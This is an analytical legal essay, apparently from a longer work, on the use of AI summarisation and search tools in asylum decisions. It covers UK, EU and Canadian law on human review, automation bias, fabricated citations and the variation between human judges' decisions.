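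In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) argue that an official who defers uncritically to software built in her own department probably fetters her discretion, and that one who defers to an outside company's software may be improperly delegating it. Despite the title, their legal argument is not about the claimant's chance to answer. They want departments to prevent the problem when they buy software, by checking how each system divides the work between people and machines.

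In their checklist, they recommend that when a machine is clearly better at part of a task, officials should have no power to interfere with its output. That may improve accuracy, but if that part belongs to a decision Parliament has given to an official, barring her from departing from the output looks a lot like the fettering they warn against in their legal argument.

Zerilli and colleagues also looked at policing, immigration, welfare and healthcare in France, Germany, the United States, India, Australia and Canada. They found that legal concerns about fairness arising from automation bias had not been a major issue in any of the six countries, though they expected more litigation over public-sector algorithms. This could mean that over-reliance was rare, or that the people it harmed had no way of finding out.

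### Proving what influenced the official

Both arguments depend on what a claimant can prove. Yusuf would need different evidence for each duty:

| Duty | What Yusuf has to show | Where the evidence would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding for oneself | The official let the output settle the claim | Her own account, or patterns across many cases |
| Weighing the evidence | She overlooked the night visit | The transcript and the refusal letter |
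| Making enough inquiries | No reasonable official would have stopped there | The transcript, the letter and search logs |
| Avoiding mistakes of fact | She relied on something verifiably wrong | The transcript or public documents |
| Letting him answer | She relied on material he never saw | The summary, and proof that she had it |
| Giving reasons | The letter skips a point in his favour | The letter |

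For most of these duties, a claimant can argue a breach without mentioning the software, which supports Kazim and Tomlinson's view that existing law can address much of the problem. Zerilli and colleagues' argument is weaker, because fettering and delegation both depend on the official's state of mind, and an honest official may not know that a summary influenced her.

Records could fill part of the gap. Norris told Parliament that the questions officials ask are logged and "auditable". A log could show that Yusuf's official asked about water committees and never about militias, and the refusal might repeat a phrase from the tool's answer. But the log would not show what she read next, and it may not show what answer she saw unless a copy was saved. Kazim and Tomlinson think decision data across many cases would reveal more if the government collects it in enough detail and publishes it,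 which they do not take for granted.

Error rates don't prove an individual case either. Home Office specialists failed 22% of the live summaries they checked. If that is all Yusuf knows, the chance that his own summary would have failed is about 22%. If, to take an invented figure, half of such summaries affect the official's reasoning, the chance that this happened to him is

$$0.22\times 0.5=0.11,$$

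or 11%, when a court would normally want to find it more likely than not. The same figures imply about 110 affected decisions in every 1,000, which is much more useful to somebody challenging the system as a whole.

Proving an error may not be enough, because since 2015 a court hearing a judicial review must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the result would have been much the same without the error. Yusuf would have to explain why the night visit might have changed the outcome, and to do that he would have to return to the militia and the evidence about the valley.

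### The 2026 opinion on the Home Office's tools

Unlike Zerilli and colleagues, Allen, Masters and Jackson set fettering and delegation aside in a footnote because, from what they knew of ACS and APS, officials were using the tools as aids and still deciding for themselves. They add that this could change depending on how officials use the tools in practice.

They rely instead on inquiry, relevant evidence, mistakes of fact and fairness. They argue that the Home Office has a heightened *Tameside* duty to investigate the tools themselves, because so much depends on an asylum decision. It should measure how often each tool is wrong and how it affects the quality of decisions, check whether it is biased and whether something simpler would save as much time, and then keep monitoring it. One alternative they suggest is software that labels the transcript, so that an official can see which paragraphs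 mention torture and read them in the claimant's own words.

On evidence and mistakes, the Open Rights Group opinion concludes that "no issue would arise" from an official reading a summary if she also properly considers all the source material. Relying on the summary instead would create a significant risk that her decision is unlawful. The opinion applies similar reasoning to Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids sending anyone to a country where they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment and requires the state to assess that risk rigorously. It concludes that leaving the decision to AI would breach Article 3, but that using AI as an aid need not, given proper safeguards and human review.

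The opinion is firmest about secrecy. According to the opinion, claimants have a common-law right to know that officials are using AI on their claim and how, and to see what it produced, and the Home Office is probably acting unlawfully by not telling them. The opinion accepts that a judge might find it useful to read a summary of a long correspondence before a hearing, because the parties would be there to correct it. Yusuf has no chance to correct a summary before the official decides. The opinion also argues that inaccurate or undisclosed summaries breach data-protection law.

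The Home Office responds that people make the decisions. Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* quotes a spokesperson as replying in March that "AI will not decide asylum claims". The department also relies on officials' duty to read all the evidence, which Norris confirmed to Parliament after the opinion came out. By October, the department was saying that the tools "cannot be used in isolation" and only help officials navigate interview records and policy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

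The barristers wrote in their opinion that they could find no clear guidance telling officials to consider all the original material, but they also quoted a Home Office reply to an information request that referred to a requirement to review the full transcript. If officials do read everything, that answers much of the opinion, including most of its argument about overlooked evidence.

A court might not need proof that every official obeys an instruction to read everything. In *R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a policy is generally unlawful only if it authorises or approves unlawful conduct, and a risk that some people will ignore it is not enough. The instruction would probably pass that test. The barristers cite the same judgment for a stricter rule under Article 3, that a policy must not expose people to a significant risk of treatment the article forbids. Under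 that rule, much would depend on how often officials skip the transcript, and nobody has published that figure.

The Home Office's answer does not address secrecy. Even an official who reads every page may misunderstand Yusuf in a way he could have corrected had he seen the summary. The answer also only partly addresses the duty to test the tools. In *Bridges* (2020), a case about live facial recognition in South Wales, the police pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The Court of Appeal held that this was not enough to meet their duty under the Equality Act to consider discrimination, partly because people make mistakes too. The force should have tried to find out whether the software was biased, even though its maker treated the training data as a trade secret.

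*Bridges* is the strongest English authority against treating human review as a sufficient safeguard, but it concerned the equality duty, not the accuracy of summaries. Many other provisions of the Equality Act do not apply to immigration decisions in the usual way. The Home Office carried out an equality assessment for the pilots but declined to publish it.

The barristers also assess the tools against the *AI Playbook*, the government's February 2025 guidance to departments. Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy* reports that the Home Office has since confirmed that it did not follow the *Playbook*'s principles. In its explanation, the Home Office referred to the pilots, which ended before the guidance came out. The barristers think it unlikely that the Home Office has a direct legal duty to follow the *Playbook* as a whole, but they expect courts to use it when judging what is reasonable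 and fair.

The borders inspector may examine the use of these tools before a court rules on it. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while drawing up next year's programme, but will not confirm which topics are under consideration.

### Courts that have ruled on assisted decisions

Canada's Federal Court avoided the problem of proof by treating the software as beside the point. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an Iranian businessman challenged the refusal of a work permit, arguing that Chinook, a program that arranges applicants' information for visa officers, had shaped the decision. The judge accepted that software had assembled some of the input but found that an officer had made the decision. What mattered was whether the decision was reasonable on the record, with or without artificial intelligence, and the court upheld it. (Canada's immigration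 department says that Chinook contains no AI.)

This approach is simple, and a claimant can win without proving anything about a program. But it protects him only against faults that show up in the reasons or the record. If the officer writes two sensible paragraphs about elected water committees, and there is nothing about a militia in the record, the decision will look reasonable.

In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis, whose judge had read a report rating him a high risk on COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. The court allowed judges to keep using such scores but not to let them determine a sentence, and it required each report to carry written warnings about the program's limits. It upheld Loomis's sentence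 partly because the judge had said he would have imposed the same one without the score.

Research on deference to machines gives good reason to doubt that kind of assurance, even when it is sincere, and the evidence for standing warnings is mixed. Still, Loomis, unlike Yusuf, knew about the score and had seen it, so his lawyer could argue about it before sentencing.

In *Pintarich* (2018), Australia's Full Federal Court held by two to one that a letter from the tax office was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. A tax officer had entered some details into a computer template, which produced the letter. It appeared to excuse Mr Pintarich from the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum, but the tax office later demanded the interest. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought that the law had to adapt to automation and that the letter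 should count as a decision.

English courts need not follow *Pintarich*, and applying it to asylum would have odd results. If an official signed a machine-drafted refusal without any thought, Yusuf could argue that the Home Office still had to decide his claim, but the Home Office could use the same argument to withdraw a grant of asylum made in the same way. An official who reads the summary, thinks for two minutes and refuses has plainly gone through a mental process, so the ruling would not help claimants challenge ordinary over-reliance.

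Courts in the EU start from the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Collado Lopez argues that a formal right of appeal does not satisfy Article 47 if the asylum seeker knows nothing about how the automated system works. The argument draws on *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), in which the EU's Court of Justice noted that opaque automated processing can leave people unable to decide whether to bring a challenge. That case concerned the screening of air passengers' data, so how far it applies to asylum is still uncertain.

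### Decisions that cite documents nobody can find

Invented material is the easiest fault to prove. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited* describes a woman whom the Home Office proposed to return to Morocco. The refusal letter cited a July 2021 CPIN as showing that Morocco offered enough protection for women in her circumstances. The Upper Tribunal judge could not find the note in public records, and the Home Office's country researchers could not confirm that it existed. He concluded that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed".

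The judge also suggested that the letter read like AI-generated text. That is an inference from the wording, and a person can also invent or misremember a reference. The refusal was weak whether or not AI wrote the letter. The case fits Kazim and Tomlinson's simpler category almost perfectly, because the official's reasons depended on a document, and anyone can check whether the Home Office has published it.

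It also tests the Home Office's assurance that officials read the sources. Anyone who tried to open the July 2021 note would have discovered the problem. The official appears to have relied on a country document without looking at it, whatever produced the citation.

Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that an adjudicator in Canada took away the refugee status of a man who had lived there since 2016, relying partly on a citation to something that did not exist. A Federal Court judge said the error undermined the decision. As in the Moroccan case, a false citation is a fault whether or not software wrote it.

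Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. They also involve the most visible kind of error, which is much easier to find than an omission.

Tribunals have much more experience with lawyers who cite invented judgments. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) reports that a tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee had reached 76 confirmed or suspected UK cases by September 2026. *Judge blasts lawyer for using AI after he cited ‘entirely fictitious’ cases* (Evans, 2025) describes an asylum appeal in which the judge found that the barrister had also tried to hide what he had done.

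The tribunals require whoever presents the material to check it. In *MS (Professional conduct; AI generated documents) Bangladesh* (2025), the Upper Tribunal warned lawyers that citing false authorities from a language model is likely to lead to referral to their regulator. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* ("UK" is the claimant's initials), it complained that such citations send a judge "on a fool's errand". The judges stressed that a regulated lawyer's primary duty is to the tribunal and to the cause of truth and justice.

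The same principle would make the official who signs a refusal responsible for every document it cites. But while Yusuf's barrister could lose her career for citing a judgment that does not exist, an asylum official has no professional regulator. If a court quashes a refusal because it cites a CPIN that does not exist, the Home Office usually decides the claim again.

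## What statutes say about human review

Legislators have also written rules specifically for automation, with different triggers. In EU data-protection law, the trigger is whether a person took part in the decision. In the EU's AI Act it is the software's purpose, and in Canada's directive it is how much harm the decision could do. The drafters mostly had scores and automatic refusals in mind, so it is often hard to tell whether the rules cover a tool that only gives an official something to read.

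### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, protects people from decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of asylum has legal effects. An authority can still automate such a decision if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Explicit consent and contractual necessity are also exceptions, but they hardly ever apply to asylum claims. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data such as religion, ethnic origin and political opinions, which an asylum file nearly always contains.

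Whether the article applies therefore depends largely on how much a person has to do before a decision stops being solely automated. Under guidelines that EU data-protection regulators adopted in 2018, a "token gesture" is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

An official who refuses Yusuf after reading only a half-page summary has not considered all the relevant data, but the software did not make the decision for her. The summary described an irrigation dispute, and she concluded that such a dispute does not make anyone a refugee. Article 22 applies much more clearly to an official who signs a refusal produced by software than to one who reaches her own decision from bad material.

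In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice extended the article to some software whose output another organisation uses. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that only the lender had made a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender could say that a person had made the final choice, and the agency, which alone knew how it had calculated the score, could say that it had made no decision.

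### Could a country summary be the decision?

The country answer in Yusuf's case would probably fail the *SCHUFA* test even if the official relied on it completely. SCHUFA's score was a prediction about one person, calculated from that person's data. The country answer is four sentences about elected water committees, which don't mention Yusuf and could be the same for any applicant. The GDPR governs personal data, so it would be relevant mainly if the official had typed details of Yusuf's claim into the search box.

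A case summary is closer, because the model writes it entirely from Yusuf's personal data, but it contains no prediction or verdict. His lawyer could argue that the label "irrigation dispute" works like a poor credit score if officials nearly always refuse claims that carry it. To show this, she would need statistics that the authority may not collect. The authority could reply that officials refuse those claims because refugee law does not protect people in private feuds, a reason that would apply whoever wrote the label.

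The dialect score is the best candidate, since it is a probability about one person. But it is hard to prove how strongly officials draw on it, and BAMF itself could not say precisely. A high refusal rate among flagged applicants would not be enough to prove strong reliance. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials refuse 80% of flagged applicants when they see the flag and 65% of similar applicants when BAMF hides it from them. The flag then changes the result for 15 applicants in every 100, which is a serious effect but much weaker than the reliance in *SCHUFA*.

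*SCHUFA* also involved two organisations, whereas an asylum office often runs the tool and takes the decision itself. The Court's concern about a gap in legal protection between the two applies less there, because the applicant knows whom to challenge. A court might simply ask whether the official played a meaningful part in the whole process.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. A significant decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rule is looser for many ordinary decisions, which an organisation may automate as long as it informs the person, lets them comment on and contest the decision, and provides human intervention if they want it.

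A tighter rule still applies to decisions based even partly on sensitive data. An organisation can automate these only with explicit consent or, broadly, where the law allows it and there is a substantial public interest. Most asylum decisions fall into this group, so a refusal could be unlawful if no official was meaningfully involved.

The 2025 Act does not define "meaningful", but it names one factor that anyone applying the test must consider, which is how far the decision was reached by profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour). This factor is useful for assessing reliance on a dialect score, but much less useful for a summary that does not evaluate a person. Ministers can also make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. These could settle some arguments, though the government would be setting a standard for its own departments.

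The ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection*, which it wrote for the old Article 22, is more specific. Reviewers must not apply a recommendation routinely. They need real influence over the result, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and they must weigh it alongside all the available input data and any other relevant factors. The ICO also warns that automation bias can make a review meaningless. By this standard, an official using ACS would have to read the transcript, because it is the input data. But the ICO assumes that there is a recommendation to go against, and the summary of Yusuf's interview contains none.

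The UK has no legislation specifically regulating AI, according to the barristers who advised Open Rights Group. The government's *AI Playbook* calls for departments to have "meaningful human control at the right stage". The stage matters for ACS and APS because, as the barristers point out, these tools write new text for the official instead of indexing the original documents, and may filter out crucial information in the process. A review that starts with the finished summary comes after any such filtering.

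### The EU AI Act's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts duties on the developer of a tool (the "provider") and the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). Most of the relevant duties apply only to the "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III. One is software that helps authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including by assessing the reliability of evidence. Others are lie detectors, risk assessments of people entering a country, and software that helps judges research and interpret facts and law.

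Article 6(3) lets the developer exempt a listed tool in four situations:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing documents in fixed folders.
- It improves work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It performs a task that is only preparatory to the assessment.

A tool that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. For any other tool, the developer decides whether the exemption applies and must keep a record of its reasoning, which the authorities can request.

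The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for explaining these categories, ACCORD reports. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) followed in May. The final version could differ, but the draft is clear that a developer cannot take a tool out of the high-risk category just by requiring a person to check its output. The person's role matters only as evidence that the tool's own task is narrow or preparatory.

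The AI Act requires authorities to provide human review when a tool is high-risk. The GDPR takes almost the reverse approach, because Article 22 does not apply to decisions that have had meaningful human review. This gives authorities a reason to exaggerate how much review takes place.

### Three tools under the draft guidelines

The AI Act does not govern the UK Home Office's decisions, but tools like ACS and APS, along with Germany's dialect software, are good test cases for the Act's categories.

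| Tool | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Dialect scorer | High-risk |
| Summariser that only condenses the interview | Exempt as preparatory |
| Summariser that comments on credibility or applies the legal test | High-risk |
| Country search that returns general background | Probably exempt as preparatory |
| Country search that reads the applicant's file and flags contradictions | High-risk |

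The dialect scorer is easy to classify. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a web page of examples, lists software that infers a likely region of origin from recorded speech as high-risk if officials use the result in their reasoning and in choosing country information. The scorer would still be high-risk if its score were only one indication among many, as the government argues, because the category covers software that assists with decisions as well as software that makes them.

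The same examples exempt software that produces "neutral summaries for the file" because they class this as a preparatory task. A tool loses the exemption if it suggests an outcome or next steps, assesses credibility, adds things the applicant did not say, or connects the account to the legal test. An ordinary design choice, such as having the model sort Yusuf's statements under the Convention reasons, could therefore remove the exemption. Outsiders cannot check whether ACS would qualify because the Home Office has not released the prompt.

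There is a good argument that the Commission is wrong about neutral summaries. It exempts a document-filing tool only if the tool neither ranks documents by importance nor leaves any out, and a summary leaves out most of the transcript. "The claimant fears reprisals after a dispute over irrigation fees" is neutral in tone and contains no recommendation, but it could still cause Yusuf to lose his case. The Commission also wants developers to read the exemptions narrowly and use them only for tools that do not materially influence the outcome. Nobody can know whether a summariser meets that condition without testing how officials use it.

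The draft is more cautious about software used by judges. It treats plain transcription of a hearing as outside the high-risk category, but says that software which also summarises or selects the key arguments could fall within it. Software that summarises Yusuf's evidence might then be exempt when the official uses it and high-risk when the appeal judge does, although only the judge would have lawyers present to correct the summary.

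The search tool is the hardest to classify. The draft extends "assistance" to early steps that analyse interviews, documents or country information relevant to the decision. Under the draft, however, supplying general background can be preparatory, as when a tool gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines. A program that returns the CPIN's section on water committees looks much like that example, but one that checks Yusuf's transcript against the CPIN and flags a conflict is plainly high-risk.

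APS falls between these, because it writes an answer to whatever the official asks. In the part on courts, the draft distinguishes search engines from software that goes beyond retrieval to "assign a meaning, resolve an ambiguity, or draw legal conclusions". If that distinction also applied to asylum offices, explaining to the official what a "water committee" is would count as high-risk, and the mistake in Yusuf's case was in that explanation. But the Commission does not draw the distinction in its asylum examples, so a developer could reasonably claim the exemption.

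Suppose one assistant summarises the interview, picks out "irrigation dispute" and automatically searches the country notes for it. The European Commission would assess these connected tools as a single system. An assistant that steers the analysis of a claim is high-risk even if some of its parts would be exempt on their own.

Before the draft was published, ACCORD had warned that almost any use of AI in an asylum procedure might be high-risk unless an exemption applied, and had questioned whether one could apply where fundamental rights are at stake. It expected its own project to be less affected because the project supports research and plays no part in decisions. That reasoning seems right for software that helps a researcher write a general report, but it is weaker when an official uses the same software to answer a question about one claim.

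### Article 14 and automation bias

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names and connects in particular with systems that provide "information or recommendations" for human decisions.

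That description fits ACS and APS very well. But Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not cover a summariser or search tool that qualifies as preparatory, even though it is the provision that best describes such a tool's main danger. Elsewhere in the same draft, the European Commission gives this danger as one reason lie detectors are high-risk, explaining that over-reliance and automation bias can influence an official who makes the final decision.

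An authority that uses a high-risk tool must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must tell applicants that it is using the tool to help decide about them. An applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in an adverse decision. In the EU, Yusuf's chance of learning that software summarised his interview could therefore depend on whether the developer had exempted it. The developer must register an exempted tool in an EU database, but entries for asylum tools go in a section that the public cannot see.

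In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier doubt that the Act should target awareness of automation bias. They argue that its focus on developers neglects causes of the bias in a system's design and in the setting where people use it, and that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. The psychological evidence supports them, particularly on errors of omission, which Skitka's students made just as often after learning about them. A developer could meet an awareness duty with a training slide while the authority still gave officials too little time to read the transcript.

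Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to incorporate research on how people use such systems, and to hold the authority responsible as well as the developer. For instance, a standard could require tests with planted omissions, which would measure whether officials notice omissions rather than whether they know that omissions occur.

### When the AI Act's rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

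One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard, on quality management. The rest were still under development.

Tools already in service before the new date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Germany's dialect software, in use since 2017, could therefore run for 13 years before the high-risk rules apply to it. When the rules apply to a summariser will depend largely on whether replacing its underlying language model counts as a significant design change.

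The European Parliament and Council also weakened a duty that applies to all AI tools, including exempt ones. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they have to take measures to help staff develop it. They can satisfy the new wording by offering a course, even if officials learn little from it.

### EU rules on country information

Asylum law regulates the content of country information more than how officials obtain it. The EU's Asylum Procedures Regulation, which has applied since June 2026, requires authorities to examine each claim individually, objectively and impartially. They must take account of relevant, precise and up-to-date information about the applicant's country at the time of the decision, including how the authorities there apply the law. A 2013 directive, which still governs older claims, has a similar rule and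 calls for information from various sources.

These duties apply however the AI Act classifies the software. An answer that relies on the 2019 irrigation report, written before the commander took over, is out of date. A general statement that farmers elect the committees may also be too imprecise for a claim from one valley, though this is harder to argue when no report covers that valley. If a tool searches only one government's notes, it is harder to show that the information came from various sources.

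EU law also makes the state responsible for some of the research. In *M.M.* (2012), an Irish case, the Court of Justice held that if an applicant's evidence is incomplete or out of date, the authority must cooperate actively with the applicant to assemble what is missing. It noted that a state may have better access to certain documents. An authority that already pays for machine translation would struggle to argue that Yusuf should have found and translated the local radio article himself.

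Under the 2013 directive, applicants and their lawyers can see the country information that the authority took into account. It is unclear whether this means the reports in the database or the generated answer the official read. A lawyer would need to see both to discover that the answer had left out a qualification.

### Canada's graded directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has bound most federal departments since 2019, sets the human role in a decision according to the stakes. It covers technology that assists an official's judgement as well as technology that replaces it. Before using a system, a department must answer a long questionnaire about the project, the data and the likely effects, and publish the results. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level.

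| Level | Score | Expected effects | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none | The system may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate and probably reversible | The system may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High and difficult to reverse | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A person makes the final decision |

The grading keeps officials from spending time on trivial decisions and lets departments know early what they will have to do. But the score combines many features of a project, so a project with serious consequences may not be assigned a high level. Departments also get a 15% reduction in the score if they earn at least 80% on the questions about safeguards. Good safeguards deserve some credit, but this reduction can remove the main safeguard, which is having a person make the final decision. For example, a project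 at 55% would drop to about 47%, moving from level III to level II, where that is no longer required.

The directive is also hard to apply to information tools, because it covers systems that make a decision or a related assessment about a client, and an answer about water committees does neither. Even at level IV, where a person must make the final decision, an official who bases that decision on a faulty summary meets that requirement.

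### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the American technology policy scholar Ben Green, surveys 41 policies, some proposed and some in force. They take three main approaches: restricting decisions made by a machine alone, preserving officials' discretion to depart from its output, and requiring human involvement to be meaningful. Green compared what these policies expect of people with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies assume. People often follow bad advice from algorithms, and when they override a system they frequently make the result worse.

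Green's second objection is that the rules can do harm. A human reviewer makes a questionable system look safe, so an agency can adopt software that it could not otherwise defend. When the system makes an error, the blame falls on the official who failed to catch it instead of on the managers who bought the system and set her workload.

Green proposes that an agency first show that using an algorithm for the decision is appropriate at all, and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then examine that case, and the system would need democratic approval before the agency could use it. For ACS, the Home Office, which now relies on an instruction to read everything, would have to show that officials notice when a summary omits something like the night visit.

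One could reply that Green's conclusion about human ability is too sweeping. Much of the research concerned risk scores or people with little experience of the task, and the Allegheny call screeners avoided many of their tool's errors. Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a person can oversee a system effectively if she has enough power over what happens, access to the relevant facts, control over her own conduct and the right intentions. An asylum official may well meet these conditions when she checks a summary of her own interview, but not when she checks a system's answer about Yusuf's valley, because she lacks access to the facts and extra powers or training would not provide it.

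This reply limits Green's claim but does little to weaken the proposal, since an agency whose staff can catch errors should be able to show that they can. A stronger objection is that agencies can turn advance justification into a formality too. The Home Office could have offered its evaluation of the ACS pilot as a justification, even though officials in that pilot saw only screened summaries. Public scrutiny might have exposed that weakness, but only if the department had to publish its methods in full.

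Approval also takes time, and delay does harm when unaided decisions are as poor as Tuckett found. Meanwhile, some officials would probably use ChatGPT without any checks, as a few already have. An agency could shorten the delay by seeking approval for a small trial first, and for general use once it had results.

The AI Act adopts a limited version of Green's idea. Before a public authority first uses a high-risk tool of the kind listed for asylum, it must assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights and describe how people will oversee it. The authority does not have to prove that the oversight works or obtain public approval. It does not have to do the assessment at all for a summariser that the developer has exempted as preparatory.

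## Which steps should stay with a person

Green wants agencies to prove that human oversight works, but they would first have to decide which steps need a person. People who want a person to keep doing a step usually argue that a person does it more accurately, that the claimant deserves to deal with a person, that somebody must answer for the result, or that the law gives the power to an official. Better software could weaken the first argument but not the others.

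### The case against a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision-maker. Human decisions are often inaccurate, biased and hard to explain. Huq prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. A system is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen, so if it estimates a 20% risk of harm for each of 100 people, about 20 of them come to harm.

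Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), argue that American agencies can lawfully use machine learning for many decisions if officials set its goals and supervise it. American courts judge a procedure's fairness partly by its risk of error, so a system that makes fewer mistakes than officials do could make the procedure fairer. Responsibility would rest with the people who choose, test and approve the system.

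Both arguments are weaker in asylum because they depend on measuring error. Too little is known about what happens to people after their return for anyone to check whether a 20% risk estimate was calibrated. Ellen Hertz, Hamilton Byrne and Gammeltoft-Hansen make this objection in Verfassungsblog's *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025), writing that the field has no "ground truth". But the same lack of ground truth means nobody can show that officials are accurate either.

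Melwani objects that when a man describes soldiers and alleys, with long silences, software turns his account into "several neat paragraphs". No accuracy test could settle this objection. If Yusuf had to choose, he would arguably prefer an accurate machine to a courteous official who sends him back to the militia. In practice he may not have to, because an official who listens to him properly is also more likely to ask about the rifles.

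### How much human decision-makers differ

The best argument for more automation is that the result of a claim can depend heavily on who decides it. *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) compared decisions across the American asylum system. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. The judge's gender and earlier career also affected the result, as did whether the applicant had a lawyer. Female judges granted asylum in 54% of cases and male judges in 37%. Female judges who had worked for a non-governmental organisation granted it in 64% (study figures charted in Pickens, 2019, *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience*).

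The gaps are just as wide in newer data. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, publishes each American immigration judge's record. In its figures for the six years to August 2025, the widest range was in San Francisco, where judges' grant rates ran from 4.8% to 97.1%.

If those two judges heard comparable claims, at least one of them was wrong very often. Suppose that half of the claimants deserved asylum. The stricter judge then wrongly refused at least 45.2% of all claimants, and the more generous one wrongly accepted at least 47.1%, an average error rate of at least 46%. Tossing a coin would give 50%. The result does not depend on the assumption of one half. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two grant rates, $e_1$ and $e_2$ the error rates and $m$ the share of claimants who deserve asylum, then

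$$\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\;\ge\;\frac{|g_1-m|+|g_2-m|}{2}\;\ge\;\frac{|g_1-g_2|}{2}.$$

These are the most extreme judges in the most divided court, and they may not have heard comparable claims. TRAC (2025) warns that a judge's rate also reflects the types of case and whether applicants are detained or have lawyers. The gap between male and female judges is probably a better guide, because differences in caseload are more likely to even out across large groups. If the two groups heard similar claims, that gap implies an average error rate of at least 8.5%.

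Similar grant rates can also hide disagreement. Two judges who each grant 50 of the same 100 claims could disagree about every one, so judges may be more inconsistent than the difference in their grant rates indicates.

Software could remove much of this variation, but consistent decisions can still be wrong, as they would be if a program refused everyone. According to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), American judges granted 38.2% of claims in August 2024 and 19.2% a year later. TRAC (2026) reports that they were denying 94% of cases by June 2026, after 279 judges, about 38% of the earlier bench, had resigned or lost their jobs in two years. A model trained on decisions from 2024 would treat Yusuf differently from one trained on decisions from 2026, though both could be highly consistent.

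The same caution applies to systems that predict decisions well. *The Human in the Feedback Loop* (Kinchin, 2024) describes a study by Chen and Eagle that predicted 82% of outcomes in over 500,000 American asylum decisions, using features that included the judge's background and the weather. This suggests that some of the decisions were arbitrary, and a program that accurately predicts an arbitrary decision may still be predicting the wrong one.

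Variation has one benefit, because conflicting decisions on similar claims give a lawyer something to investigate. If a shared tool leads every official to refuse these claims, the refusals don't look unusual. But once someone discovers a consistent error, a single correction can help everyone it affects. Schoenholtz and colleagues rejected quotas for judges and recommended better training and a more independent appeal system, which would aim to make decisions better as well as more consistent.

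### Framing the question and choosing sources

ACUTE, the project described earlier, supports AI for finding, translating and summarising country information, but it will not build tools for preparing interviews, making decisions or writing legal arguments. This limit applies to ACUTE's own work and is not a call for a ban. Its working group brings together 11 research units, including the Home Office's, and ACCORD's *Artificial Intelligence for Country of Origin Information* gives its end date as December 2029. The Home Office's researchers take part while their department gives officials APS to use both before interviews and when writing decisions.

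The project does not leave even research questions entirely to people, since ACCORD suggests that software could propose some from an interview transcript. The argument for keeping a person involved is accuracy. Home Office researchers start from standard questions for common types of claim, but the Home Office expects them to adapt these as new issues emerge. Somebody has to notice that rifles are odd in a dispute over irrigation and change the question. Software can safely add questions to a list, because an official can ignore a bad one, but letting it decide that the list is complete is much riskier.

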